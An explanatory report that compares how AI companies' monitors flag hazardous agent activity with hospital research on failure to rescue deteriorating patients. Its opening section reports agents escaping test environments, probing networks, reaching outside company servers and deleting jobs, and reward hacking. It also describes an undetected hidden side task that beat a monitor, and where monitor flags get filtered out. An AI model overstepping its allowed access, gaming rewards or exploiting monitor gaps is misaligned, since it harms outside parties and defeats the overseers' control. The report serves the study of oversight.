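# From warning to response: why AI monitoring systems flag hazards that no one acts on in time

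## What is the gap between a flag and an action, and how is it measured?

AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps, running commands, reading files and calling other software. The companies that build them also run monitors, which are programs, often AI models themselves, that read what an agent does and mark, or flag, suspicious activity. A flag does not necessarily stop anything. In most systems, somebody has to see it, understand that it points to a real hazard and pass it to a person who can act, and that person has to act before harm follows. Hospitals face much the same sequence when a patient's condition worsens after an operation. Since 1992, medical researchers have called it a "failure to rescue" when the patient then dies.

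On 27 June 2026, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about a port sweep (a systematic probing of a network for open entry points) inside the company's research systems. Responders traced it to agents in a test of hacking ability, which were using a software storage service as a message board and as a way into the network. OpenAI later wrote in its technical report that the on-call staff had advised that stopping the run was not required. Two weeks later, agents in such tests were running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists the alert among several signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The tool worked on 27 June and people investigated its alert, but the run continued.

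### The path of a flag

In an April 2026 risk update, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its own pipeline in enough detail to follow a flag from start to finish.

After an employee gives a Claude agent a task, a monitor (another Claude model) may read the transcript. One monitor covered every output with extended reasoning from the most common agent set-ups. A second covered a 25% sample of exchanges in which those agents took actions, and 0.2% of other internal traffic that showed signs of tool use. The second monitor flags about 1% of what it reads. Filters for common sources of false positives then remove 95% of those flags, so 100,000 monitored exchanges yield roughly 1,000 flags, of which about 50 remain after filtering.

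The next step is triage, which sorts flags by severity. Software summarises the remaining transcripts and shows the most concerning ones to researchers, who read about 50 agent runs a week. A reviewer who finds something strange reports it on the company's internal Slack, where staff weigh how much effort an investigation deserves. The final stage is containment, in which someone with the necessary authority pauses the agent, revokes its access or reverses what it did.

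Flags can drop out well before any person sees them. Anthropic tested the filters behind the sampling monitor by adding five transcripts from an internal attack exercise to a day's traffic, and four passed through. With so few transcripts, the result is compatible with a true survival rate anywhere from under 30% to over 99%. Anthropic ran no such test on the filters behind its other monitor, and it regularly updates the filters without measuring how the changes affect detection. Flags on real incidents have been lost too. In two incidents, Claude Mythos Preview, the model that the update covers, inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs on a computing cluster. The monitor flagged both, but neither flag reached a reviewer through the pipeline. Anthropic thinks this is probably because the filters favour activity that could lead to catastrophe.

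All of this is offline monitoring, which GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* defines as review of actions after the agent has executed them. Real-time monitoring checks each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a real-time classifier that the company built for its test environments after its models had broken into real computer systems. When the classifier flags an attempt to escape the environment, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human, who then decides whether the stop was right. Offline review can only limit or undo damage that has already begun, so Anthropic counts it as a defence against threats from which the company can recover.

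### Failure to rescue, and its denominator

The hospital measure began as an attempt to explain a puzzle about death rates. As Varrella, Benzoni and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-to-rescue in surgical practice*, recount, Silber and colleagues introduced it in 1992 because some hospitals had more deaths than others without having more complications. They separated the chance that a patient develops a complication from the chance that a patient with a complication dies:

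failure-to-rescue rate = deaths among patients with complications ÷ patients with complications

Two hypothetical hospitals each have 1,000 surgical patients and ten deaths, all after complications, so both have a death rate of 1%. If 100 patients had complications at the first hospital and 50 at the second, their failure-to-rescue rates are 10% and 20%. The second hospital is better at preventing complications but worse at saving patients who have them, and neither difference is visible from the death rate alone.

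The formula is simple, but people have argued about its denominator ever since. Varrella and colleagues cite a review that found 131 different complications in use across 295 studies, with a median of ten per study. A longer list of complications tends to lower the rate. If the first hospital also counts 100 patients with minor complications, none of whom die, its rate falls from 10% to 5% with no change in care. *Failure to Rescue* (Tokareva and Romano, 2025) describes a long dispute over the official American measure. Critics objected to counting complications that began before the operation or before the patient's transfer to the hospital. The federal agency in charge has since narrowed the group of patients and now counts all deaths within 30 days of the first eligible operation.

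For AI systems the matching quantity would be:

failure-to-rescue rate = genuine flagged hazards not contained before harm ÷ genuine flagged hazards

This denominator is much harder to estimate. Hospitals can estimate theirs from administrative records they already keep. An AI company learns whether a flag was genuine only if someone investigates it, and in a pipeline like Anthropic's the filters discard most flags unread. The formula also leaves out hazards that no monitor flagged. A company whose monitor caught only the most blatant cases might contain nearly all of them and so report an excellent rate, which means little without an estimate of the total number of hazards.

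That total is hard to establish even for a company that searches for it. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its test transcripts for cases in which its models had reached real systems, and reported three. In August it came across transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first pass picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and the review found the same four incidents. The scan looked for only one kind of hazard, and it could only cover activity that had left a transcript.

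Some activity leaves no record of flags. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, the classifiers that block biological misuse were off for nearly a year on traffic from Anthropic's feedback contractors, some 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned them off also turned off the logging of their flags. A later review of retained transcripts found no evidence of worrying misuse, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the company's conclusion that other, similar issues unknown to it are now more likely. In another case from the risk report, an unmonitored agent deleted a large number of jobs and was discovered only because of the deletion. When hazards are discovered only through the harm they cause, harmless near misses go uncounted and the known cases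 are mostly failures.

A company can get around this problem by planting the hazards itself. If it writes 100 fake attack transcripts and feeds them into its pipeline, it knows exactly how many there are to catch. GovAI asks companies to publish what share of such transcripts reaches human review, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. It notes that these numbers are informative only if the fake attacks resemble real ones.

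### Recognise, relay, react

A single rate does not show at which step rescue fails. In *Failure to Rescue Deteriorating Patients*, Burke, Downey and Almoudaris (2022) searched the medical literature from 2006 to early 2018, assessed 52 articles in full and sorted them under three headings: recognise, relay and react. Staff may fail to recognise a complication, they may recognise it but fail to relay the information to the care team, or the team may know but react late or wrongly.

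Tokareva and Romano give the example of a healthy woman who becomes breathless, with a racing heart, two days after a hysterectomy. These are signs of a blood clot in the lung. If nobody recognizes what they mean, nobody orders the right tests, treatment starts late, and the patient dies of a treatable condition.

For AI agents, the corresponding steps are recognition, escalation and containment. Anthropic has published a case in which recognition failed. Its automated monitors flagged faulty training environments, some of which rewarded models for cheating, but human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Burke and colleagues' scheme for hospitals begins with staff recognising a complication, but in an AI company, software may discard a warning before anyone can recognise the problem. An account of AI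 monitoring therefore needs two earlier steps, raising the flag and passing it through the software filters.

### Five timestamps

Time matters as much as the count of losses, and five moments are enough to describe it:

- Onset: the hazardous activity begins.
- Flag: a monitor or a person first marks it.
- Recognition: a person understands that the flag points to a real hazard.
- Escalation: someone with the authority and means to act learns of it.
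- Containment: an action ends the hazard's progress.

The response interval runs from the first flag to containment. The detection delay, which runs from onset to the first flag, is measured separately and can be long even when the response interval is short. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at outside vendors used a software flaw in April 2026 to get a key to Anthropic's models, which gave access to Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks. An outside tip alerted the company, which contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The response interval was well under 1% of the time the access lasted, so a faster response would have made almost no difference, whereas earlier detection would have ended the access days sooner.

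In OpenAI's case, by contrast, the detection delay was about a day and the response interval about eight days. Agents obtained administrator access to the storage service on 26 June, the alert came on 27 June, and OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July. But the detection delay depends on which event counts as onset. If it is the agents' first message on the improvised board, posted on 12 May, the delay is more than six weeks. Anyone who publishes such intervals needs to state which event they are measured from.

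Recognition is the hardest of the five events to put a date on, because it happens in someone's head. The first written record of someone treating the flag as a real problem is probably the best available substitute. Escalation and containment usually leave a pager alert, a ticket or a log entry.

OpenAI has since set targets that fit this scheme. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. If the teams on call cannot conclusively show within another 30 minutes that a severe flag is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If both targets are met, the response interval for severe flags would be about an hour. Whether that is short enough depends on the hazard. Inside Hugging Face's systems, the agents went from running code in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters in under 13 hours. A response within an hour might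 have come in time, but a weekly review would have been too late.

### The chain model

A rough model puts the steps together. For rescue to succeed, a monitor has to flag the hazard, the flag has to survive the filters, a person has to recognise it, the right person has to hear of it, and containment has to come before harm. If each chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, the chance of rescue is the product of all five:

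P(rescue) = P(flag) × P(survives filters) × P(recognised) × P(escalated) × P(contained in time)

The values below are invented for illustration. The last column gives the chance of rescue if that link alone improves to 0.99.

| Link | Chance | Rescue if this link rises to 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor flags the hazard | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Flag survives the filters | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| A person recognises the hazard | 0.80 | 0.47 |
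| The right person hears of it | 0.80 | 0.47 |
| Containment comes in time | 0.70 | 0.54 |

With the starting values, the product is 0.38, so the system fails to contain over 60% of hazards, although no single link looks terrible. Raising the monitor from 0.95 to 0.99 removes four-fifths of its misses but raises the product only to 0.40. Even a perfect monitor would leave it at 0.40, because every hazard it catches still has to pass through the four weaker links. Raising recognition from 0.80 to 0.95 raises the product to 0.45.

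There is some evidence for the model's flagging input, but it is uneven. In one set of tests, Anthropic's sampling monitor caught 97% of attempts by agents with extended reasoning to pursue a hidden side task. It caught almost none of the attempts that used the best strategy devised by a tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The evidence for the filters is the test with five transcripts. Anthropic gives no figures for the last three links in its update, and says it did not evaluate how well its follow-up investigations work. The model is therefore more useful for identifying missing data than for making predictions.

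The links may also depend on one another, so a change to one can shift the next. Suppose the monitor reaches 0.99 by flagging far more activity, and reviewers with longer queues now recognise 76% of hazards instead of 80%. The product still rounds to 0.38 but is slightly lower than before, so the better monitor has not improved the overall result.

Averages can also hide a split between easy and hard cases. Suppose half of all hazards are blatant, so monitors always flag them and people always recognise them. The other half are subtle, with a 0.9 chance of being flagged and a 0.6 chance of being recognised. The averages are still 0.95 and 0.80, but with the other links unchanged, the chance of rescue is 0.50 for the blatant half and 0.27 for the subtle half. A company that tests its pipeline mainly with blatant attacks will measure the first figure and may mistake it for the overall chance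 of rescue.

Anthropic argues that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance to catch it. If each chance has a 0.38 probability of success, two independent chances have a 0.62 probability of at least one success. But they are independent only if the reviewer assesses the second flag without relying on the first decision, and a reviewer who has dismissed one flag as harmless may well dismiss the next for the same reason.

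## Why do hospital patients die after staff have seen the warning signs?

The failure-to-rescue rate is only useful if hospitals differ in how many patients they save once something has gone wrong. In 2009 Ghaferi, Birkmeyer and Dimick showed that American hospitals differ a great deal. They took the records of 84,730 patients who had general or vascular surgery between 2005 and 2007, adjusted for how ill the patients were, ranked the hospitals by death rate and divided them into five groups. According to NEJM Clinician, which summarises medical research for doctors, the study covered more than 150 hospitals, and those with high and low mortality performed a similar mix of operations.

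| | Lowest-mortality fifth | Highest-mortality fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths among all patients | 3.5% | 6.9% |
| Patients with any complication | 26.9% | 24.6% |
| Patients with a major complication | 16.2% | 18.2% |
| Deaths among patients with a major complication | 12.5% | 21.4% |

The worst hospitals had slightly fewer complications overall and slightly more major ones. They differed most from the best group in the last row, the death rate after a major complication. Multiplying the last two rows gives the deaths that followed a major complication, about 2.0 per 100 patients in the best group and 3.9 in the worst. Matching the best group's rate of major complications alone would have lowered the worst hospitals' figure only to 3.5, while matching its death rate after those complications alone would have lowered it to 2.3.

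Other kinds of surgery show a similar pattern. *In-hospital mortality and failure to rescue following hepatobiliary surgery in Germany* covers liver and bile-duct operations nationwide. Complication rates barely varied with the number of operations a hospital performed, but after major resections, 29.4% of patients with complications died at the hospitals with the fewest operations, compared with 21.4% at those with the most. In *Trauma complications and in-hospital mortality*, the failure-to-rescue rate was 13.6% at high-mortality hospitals and 7.4% at low-mortality ones. Complication rates differed more in that study, with pneumonia and clotting disorders more common at the high-mortality hospitals.

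### Staffing and other hospital traits

Nurses do most of the watching on a ward, so researchers studied their workload early on. In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction*, Aiken, Clarke and colleagues (2002) linked a survey of 10,184 nurses in 168 Pennsylvania hospitals to the records of 232,342 surgical patients. Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication. The increases compound, so the odds are about 31% higher at eight patients per nurse than at four. Overall, 8.4% of patients with complications died. If that were the rate at four patients per nurse, the rate at eight would be almost 11%.

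Aiken and colleagues compared hospitals at a single point in time. They adjusted for size, teaching status and technology, but hospitals that can afford more nurses may be better in other ways too. *Nurse understaffing associated with adverse outcomes for surgical admissions* (Meredith, Turner and colleagues, 2024) reduced that problem by comparing each ward with its own average. The study followed 213,910 surgical admissions in four English hospital organisations and counted the days, among each patient's first five, on which the ward had fewer nursing hours per patient than usual. Each such day raised the hazard of death by 9%. Pneumonia and blood clots also became more common, so short staffing seems to cause complications as well as hamper rescue, and missed warnings can't explain the whole 9%.

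The wider staffing literature mostly links higher nurse staffing to fewer deaths, but estimates of the size of the effect vary. The meta-analysis *The association of registered nurse staffing levels and patient outcomes* found that one more nurse per patient day was associated with 16% lower odds of failure to rescue among surgical patients. *The association between multi-disciplinary staffing levels and mortality in acute hospitals* reports a significant but usually small link between nurse staffing and mortality in seven of 12 studies.

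Doctors' absence has been studied less. *Impact of Residents’ Mass Resignation in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes something close to a natural experiment, in which trainee doctors resigned together and other staff covered for them. Thirty-day mortality did not rise, and a simple comparison showed no significant change in failure to rescue. The trainees' absence predicted failure to rescue only after statistical adjustment, so the evidence for a link is suggestive at best.

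Hospital size and equipment predict these deaths less reliably, and they can't explain much unless they change what staff do when a patient worsens. *Post-Operative Care of the Cancer Patient* lists surgical volume, teaching status, number of beds and access to intensive care as the most influential traits. Johnston and colleagues' 2015 review of 42 articles likewise found lower failure-to-rescue rates at hospitals with more operations and more nurses. But in *Between-Hospital Variation in Failure to Rescue After Major Surgery*, Schwappach, Zwahlen and Havranek (2026) found that the odds of death after a complication rose with a hospital's surgical volume in Switzerland. They suggest that communication may suffer in large organisations, or that large hospitals take more difficult cases than the records show.

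### Signs missed and signs misread

Much of the research on how staff respond to warning signs comes from hospitals with a rapid response system, which gives staff fixed criteria for calling an emergency team. At one Portuguese hospital, the criteria include a heart rate below 40 or above 140, a systolic blood pressure below 90 and a sudden change in consciousness. Researchers call the part where ward staff monitor patients and call the team the afferent limb, and the team's response the efferent limb. In an afferent limb failure, a patient met the criteria but staff called the team late or not at all. Researchers have also run trials to find out whether these teams save lives.

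The failure often begins when staff don't measure a patient's vital signs. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019) reviewed 31 studies and found gaps in monitoring in all 11 that examined it. At five hospitals, only 17% of patients had complete records of their vital signs and staff reviews after major surgery. In another study, at least one vital sign was missing for 77% of patients who went on to have a serious adverse event. Staff recorded breathing rate least often, only 14–17% of the time in six studies, although trouble with breathing is one of the main reasons to call a rapid response team.

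Automated monitoring can fill in many of the missing vital signs. In a study by Tirkkonen and colleagues that Difonzo describes, documentation of vital signs was 96% on wards with automated monitoring and 74% on ordinary wards. For breathing rate, it was 75% and 17%. Yet afferent limb failure was more common on the automated wards, at 81% against 53%. Part of this difference may arise because researchers can count a failure only when an abnormality was recorded, so they have fewer chances to find one on wards that record less. But the result also shows that staff often did not call even when the abnormal reading was in the notes.

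Many hospitals use an early warning score to help staff interpret vital signs. Each sign adds points according to how far it is from normal, and a high total should prompt a response. Staff often skip the arithmetic or get it wrong, although it is simple. Van Galen and colleagues looked at measurements from the 48 hours before patients went to intensive care. Of these measurements, 43% added up to a critical score, but staff had calculated the score correctly for only 1%. In a study by Kolic and colleagues, the score was wrong for 18.9% of patients, and errors were more common when the score was high.

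Routine measurement seems to help nurses use early warning scores. Ludikhuize and colleagues compared wards whose protocol required measurements three times a day with wards that left the timing to staff. Nurses calculated the score properly 70% of the time on the protocol wards and 2% of the time on the others. In a study by Donohue and Endacott, nurses first recognised that a patient looked worse than before, then used the score to quantify the change, mainly to convince somebody else.

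### Why staff who recognise the danger do not call

In most hospitals with a response team, nurses may call it directly, but many don't. In one survey in Difonzo's review, 72% of nurses said they would call the ward doctor first. In a Canadian survey, 75.9% of nurses said they would alert the responsible physician before the team, and 15.4% mentioned fear of criticism. Radeschi and colleagues surveyed both nurses and doctors, and found that 62% of the nurses saw the covering physician as the major barrier to calling.

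Boniatti and colleagues found that doctors, who have less to fear from hierarchy, made 29.2% of their calls late, compared with 17.6% for nurses, which suggests that hierarchy is not the whole problem. Overconfidence is another plausible reason. When Shearer and colleagues investigated missed calls, staff in 51.8% of cases had believed they had the situation under control, and in another 14% they had thought their own experience made the call unnecessary. People with more authority or skill may be slower to ask for help because they expect to manage without it.

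These beliefs are often reasonable. Ward staff treat many unstable patients successfully, and a team that came for all of them would have little time for anyone else. But a clinician who is wrong about being in control has much the same evidence at the time as one who is right. Fixed calling criteria are meant to remove that judgement, but Davies and colleagues found that adherence to six such criteria was 25%, because staff gave some more weight than others.

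Patients are also at risk when no team takes responsibility for them. Sundararajan, Flabouris and Thompson (2016), in *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems*, describe patients who became stuck between specialties. Each specialist team knows its own field well but may underestimate a patient's overall risk of dying. A junior doctor then has to negotiate among departments, ordering tests and asking for opinions, while treatment is delayed. Because everyone is doing something, it can be harder to notice that nobody is in charge.

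Johnston, Arora and colleagues found the same uncertainty when they interviewed 41 people in three London hospitals, including surgeons, first-year trainees, nurses and intensive care doctors, for *Escalation of care and failure to rescue* (2014). Protocols for escalation were either unclear or did not exist, according to a summary of the study in Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*. Interviews can show how people understand a failure but not how often it happens, and there is fairly little research of any kind on why these failures happen. Monash Health's *Escalation of care Rapid Review* (2019) searched for publications from 2011 to 2016 and found 841 results, of which nine qualified for inclusion.

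A call for help can also fail to convey the danger. Wong and colleagues examined messages between nurses and doctors before patients moved to intensive care. About 39% of the patients had messages that mentioned a calling criterion, and 45% of those messages gave two or more vital signs. A doctor who reads only that a patient's pulse is fast may reasonably finish another job first. A fast pulse with falling blood pressure and rapid breathing suggests an emergency, but the doctor can recognize it from the message only if the nurse includes all three signs.

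### Absent seniors, nights and weekends

Escalation succeeds only if someone is free to come. Johnston and colleagues' interviewees complained that senior surgeons were hard to reach, and they also believed that senior clinicians provided too little supervision, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Escalation of care and failure to rescue* (2016). This problem probably delays earlier steps too, because a trainee who has failed to reach a consultant several times may wait longer before trying again.

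Senior help is scarcest at night. Sundararajan and colleagues cite intensive care figures showing an average of 3.6 patients per doctor by day and 8.5 by night, while the number of patients per nurse stayed at about 1.8. On wards without continuous monitoring, 62% of team calls came during the day and 38% at night. In intensive care, where staff watch patients constantly, 47% came during the day and 53% at night.

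Team calls fall at night even though cardiac arrests rise, so it is doubtful that patients are simply more stable then. The gap between day and night calls is also wider on weekdays (65% to 35%) than at weekends (56% to 44%). Illness does not follow the working week, so the most likely reason is that more people are around on weekdays to notice a problem and call. An Australian study complicates this explanation, because it found fewer calls at night but no difference between day and night in the rate of afferent limb failure. However, if staff also take fewer measurements at night, some deterioration would go unrecorded and could not count as a failure.

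### How often calls fail, and what happens after a delay

*Failure to activate the in-hospital emergency team* (Barbosa, Gomes and colleagues, 2016) examined 285 team activations at the Portuguese hospital between January 2013 and July 2015. It counted a failure when the patient had met the criteria for calling the team for more than 15 minutes before the call, and found 63 failures (22.1%). The hospital had had an emergency team since 1998, so unfamiliarity with a new system does not explain the delays.

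That figure leaves out patients for whom no one called. In the MERIT trial, a large study of response teams, staff had called the team for only 30% of the patients who met the calling criteria and then went to intensive care, Difonzo reports. So a hospital can have a 22% failure rate among the calls it receives while its staff never call for most of the patients who meet the criteria. Across nine studies in Difonzo's review, late or missed calls ranged from 21.4% to 57%. The range is wide partly because researchers set the threshold for lateness anywhere from 15 minutes to 24 hours.

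Patients usually do worse after a late call. The table first gives results, as Difonzo reports them, from studies by Calzavacca, Boniatti, Barwise and Gupta, each with colleagues, and from a later analysis of MERIT. It then gives Barbosa and colleagues' own results.

| Study | Late calls | Deaths after late calls | Deaths after prompt calls | Odds ratio for death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calzavacca | 22% (40.3% five years earlier) | – | – | 2.18 |
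| Boniatti | 21.4% | 61.8% | 41.9% | 2.2 |
| MERIT, later analysis | 30.2% | – | – | 1.79 |
| Barwise | 57% | 15% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Gupta | 24.6% | 34.7% | 21.2% | 2.0 |
| Barbosa | 22.1% | 54.0% | 50.5% | 1.15 |

Boniatti's figures are for deaths within 30 days. The odds ratios for Boniatti, Gupta and Barbosa are calculated from the percentages, and the others are as published. When deaths are common, an odds ratio of 2 means less than twice the death rate. In Boniatti's study, mortality was about one and a half times as high among patients with late calls.

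Barbosa and colleagues conclude that mortality was higher after late calls to the team (afferent limb failure), but their tests found no significant difference at the end of the team's visit (33.3% against 27.0%) or at discharge. The results also don't show that delay is harmless. The study included only 63 late calls, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio at discharge is wide, from about 0.66 to 2.0, and includes both a modest benefit from delay and the doubling that other studies found.

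### Does the delay cause the deaths?

A call for help may come late because the patient's condition is hard to assess. Someone with several chronic illnesses can have abnormal readings every day, which makes a new problem hard to spot, and is also more likely to die however quickly help comes. Castano-Avila and colleagues found that patients with delayed alerts had higher severity scores when they reached intensive care, but delay itself also makes patients sicker. Adjusting for severity at the time of the call therefore hides some of the harm the delay did, while leaving severity out may blame the delay for an illness that was already worse. In Barwise's study, the raw percentages imply an odds ratio of about 2.0, but the published one is 1.6. If adjustment explains the difference, part of the raw association came from differences between the patients.

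Some delays are deliberate, because staff may choose not to call the team about abnormal readings when a patient is dying and has decided against intensive treatment. Sundararajan and colleagues say it is still unclear how much of the excess mortality comes from late or missing decisions about end-of-life care. In the Portuguese hospital, the team's visit led to a decision to limit treatment for 14.3% of patients after late calls and about 7% after prompt ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but it is consistent with some of the late calls being for patients who were already near death.

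Any study that starts from team calls also has a selection problem. Suppose 100 patients meet the criteria and ward staff try to manage all of them alone. Eighty recover without the team, and the other 20 get a late call, after which eight die. The study records 40% mortality after late calls, although only 8% of the 100 patients died. If prompt calls for all 100 would have reduced the deaths to six, the delay caused two deaths, far fewer than a comparison of 40% with 6% suggests.

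Comparisons between hospitals also have a weakness, because they depend on which complications staff record. In an English audit of emergency surgery for perforated bowels, *Failure to rescue patients after emergency laparotomy for large bowel perforation*, 857 of 3,533 patients with a recorded complication died, a rate of 24.3%. Another 172 patients died with no complication on record. Assuming that they also had complications, as Aiken and colleagues did for such patients in Pennsylvania, would raise the rate to 27.8%.

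Schwappach and colleagues compared 61 Swiss hospitals and found that the adjusted odds of death after a complication were 3.1 times as high at the worst as at the best. They attribute 1,045 deaths over five years to worse-than-average performance, and two hospitals accounted for 39% of them. Yet differences between hospitals explained only 3.4% of the total variation in who died. They also say they have no reliable way to separate performance from differences in patients and coding. For example, a small hospital may never record a complication if the patient dies quickly, while a university hospital may code severe complications more carefully.

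But differences in how ill the patients were do not easily explain the whole gap. In the trauma study, the hospitals where more patients died had slightly lower expected mortality based on the patients' condition, 3.7% against 3.9%. Some hospitals being worse in general also does not easily explain the staffing results, which hold within wards. Delay very probably kills some patients, given how quickly sepsis or bleeding can progress, but the odds ratios of around 2 are more likely to overstate its effect than to understate it.

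### Making the call easier

Structured handover is meant to stop callers from leaving out important facts. In one version, ISBAR, the caller gives the patient's identity, the situation, the background, an assessment and a recommendation. A nurse might give the patient's name and ward, report that her breathing rate has risen from 16 to 28, add that she had an operation two days ago, say that it could be a clot, and ask the doctor to come within ten minutes. The recommendation is useful because it gives the doctor a request that he or she has to accept or refuse.

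Letting nurses call without permission goes further, since they no longer have to persuade the ward doctor. Many systems include a "worried" criterion, so that staff can call even if every reading is normal. The surveys suggest that a written right to call isn't enough by itself, since only 56% of nurses in one and 48% in another said they would use it for a patient who worried them. Familiarity may help, as the share of late calls at Calzavacca's hospital fell from 40.3% to 22% over the system's first five years. Sundararajan and colleagues advise against criticising staff for unnecessary calls, although a hospital that welcomes every call also has to avoid alarm fatigue.

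Training has mixed results. In a simulation described in Difonzo's review, 53% of nurses who had learned to use a warning score measured the patient's breathing rate, compared with 25% of the other nurses. More of the trained nurses also assessed the patient immediately, 77% against 58%, though that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. But only 11% of them calculated the score correctly. The training seems to have improved how they approached the patient more than how they used the score. Its effects may also fade. Barbosa and colleagues suspect that budget cuts to life-support training contributed to their hospital's failure rate.

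There is little evidence that these interventions save lives. Johnston and colleagues' 2015 review found five studies of interventions. Two showed fewer admissions to intensive care after hospitals introduced escalation protocols, and one showed lower mortality.

England has since tried giving patients and families the right to call for a review. Martha Mills died of sepsis in 2021, aged 13. According to the BBC's *Mother behind Martha's Rule shares scheme's early success*, an inquest found that a change in her care plan could have prevented her death, and her mother, Merope Mills, campaigned for what became Martha's Rule. Under the rule, staff ask patients at least once a day whether they feel better or worse. Staff who think colleagues are ignoring a deteriorating patient can ask a different team for a review, and patients and families can request the same review by telephone.

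NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) gives figures for September 2024 to March 2026:

| Caller | Calls | Acute deterioration | Share of calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| Total | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Calls from staff were about twice as likely as calls from families to concern real deterioration, but families still made almost two-thirds of the calls that did. Of these 4,336 calls, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. The remaining 1,832 ended with advice but no intervention. Many of the other 9,145 calls were also reasonable, since over a third raised clinical concerns such as delayed tests or problems with medication.

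From June 2025, hospitals recorded whether the patient's last warning score before the call was high enough to trigger a review. It was too low in 81% of the deterioration calls with a recorded score (1,816 of 2,255), yet about 69% of those 1,816 calls led to a transfer or a change in treatment. Families and staff evidently notice things that a score based on vital signs leaves out. In the other 439 calls, the score was high enough to trigger a review, and 82% led to a transfer or new treatment. The ordinary route may already have failed to get some of these patients a response, though the figures do not show whether anyone had already called for help.

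The helplines have not overwhelmed hospitals so far. In March 2026, 216 sites reported 1,180 calls, an average of between five and six per site, while English hospitals admit about 1.5 million patients a month. Low use may also mean that many families don't know about the service or don't like to use it.

These numbers do not show how many lives the rule has saved. Hospitals report the outcomes of their own calls, there is no comparison group, and some patients would have received the same treatment a few hours later. NHS England publishes the data as management information and warns against using it to compare escalation tools. The rollout is nevertheless going ahead before a national evaluation of outcomes, staffing and resources, for which NHS England's *1000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months* (2026) announced public research funding. The rule now applies in all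 acute hospitals, and in June 2026 the government extended it to maternity care, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Martha's Rule extended to all maternity services* (2026). Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) gives March 2028 as the deadline for emergency departments and their waiting rooms.

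## Do response teams and automated warnings improve outcomes in hospitals?

Martha's Rule gives patients and families access to rapid response systems, which hospitals already had for their own staff. Hospitals began setting up these systems in the mid-1990s, after researchers had identified signs that tend to come before a cardiac arrest. The systems spread through the United States after 2009, when the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals there, made the response to deterioration on ordinary wards a safety goal. *Failure To Rescue – Rapid Response Systems* (2024), a review by the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives this history. It is less clear whether the systems save lives, and the answer depends a good deal on which kinds of study one trusts.

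Vital signs are often abnormal for hours before a cardiac arrest, so there is time to act, but an ordinary ward lacks the staff and equipment to treat someone who is suddenly very ill. A response team brings both to the bedside, treats the patient there and decides whether to move them to intensive care. A doctor or nurse leads the team. Most members work in intensive care and leave their own patients to answer a call.

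### A worked early warning score

The version of the early warning score that the British health service uses is NEWS2, which the Royal College of Physicians (2017) published. A nurse takes six measurements, gives each between 0 and 3 points and adds 2 points if the patient needs extra oxygen. Here is an invented patient on the second day after an operation, measured twice:

| Measurement | 14:00 | Points | 15:00 | Points |
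|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaths per minute | 21 | 2 | 24 | 2 |
| Oxygen saturation | 95% | 1 | 93% | 2 |
| Extra oxygen | No | 0 | No | 0 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 112 | 0 | 104 | 1 |
| Pulse | 96 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature | 38.2 °C | 1 | 38.4 °C | 1 |
| Total | | 5 | | 8 |

The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2020) sets deadlines for responding to a patient's score. At a score of 5, the threshold for an urgent response, the nurse takes measurements every hour and informs a clinician competent to assess acute illness, who should assess the patient within 60 minutes. At 7 or more, the nurse takes measurements every half hour and the clinician's deadline is 30 minutes. If the patient does not improve, a senior clinician should come within 60 minutes.

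None of the 15:00 readings is extreme. A hospital that, like the Portuguese one, uses single thresholds instead of a total would not call its team for this patient's pulse or blood pressure. According to the Royal College of Physicians, a patient can reach a total of 12 without any extreme reading.

Patients with high scores are at greater risk of death. Among 2,003 emergency patients with sepsis, 5.5% of those who first scored 0 to 4 died within 30 days, compared with 11.3% at 5 or 6 and 27.6% at 9 or above. But predicting death accurately does not necessarily prevent it. The College concedes that it is difficult to evaluate a score separately from the response, because a good score will look bad if the response is slow. It says NEWS2 can work only if competent staff are available to respond at any hour.

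Patients may also remain at risk after the response team arrives. Sørensen and Petersen (2015), in *Performance of the efferent limb of a rapid response system*, followed up 253 calls at a Copenhagen hospital after 24 hours. The calls led to 81 transfers to intensive care, 59 of them within four hours. In 58 cases (23%), however, the patient was still on the ward with a score high enough to justify a call. Among other explanations, Sørensen and Petersen speculate that staff felt they could not call again because they had already tried it.

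### The MERIT trial

The largest randomised test of response teams is MERIT, which Hillman, Chen and colleagues (2005) reported in *Introduction of the medical emergency team (MET) system*. In this cluster-randomised trial, the researchers randomly assigned whole hospitals instead of individual patients. Twelve Australian hospitals introduced a response team, and 11 kept their existing teams, which came only for cardiac arrests.

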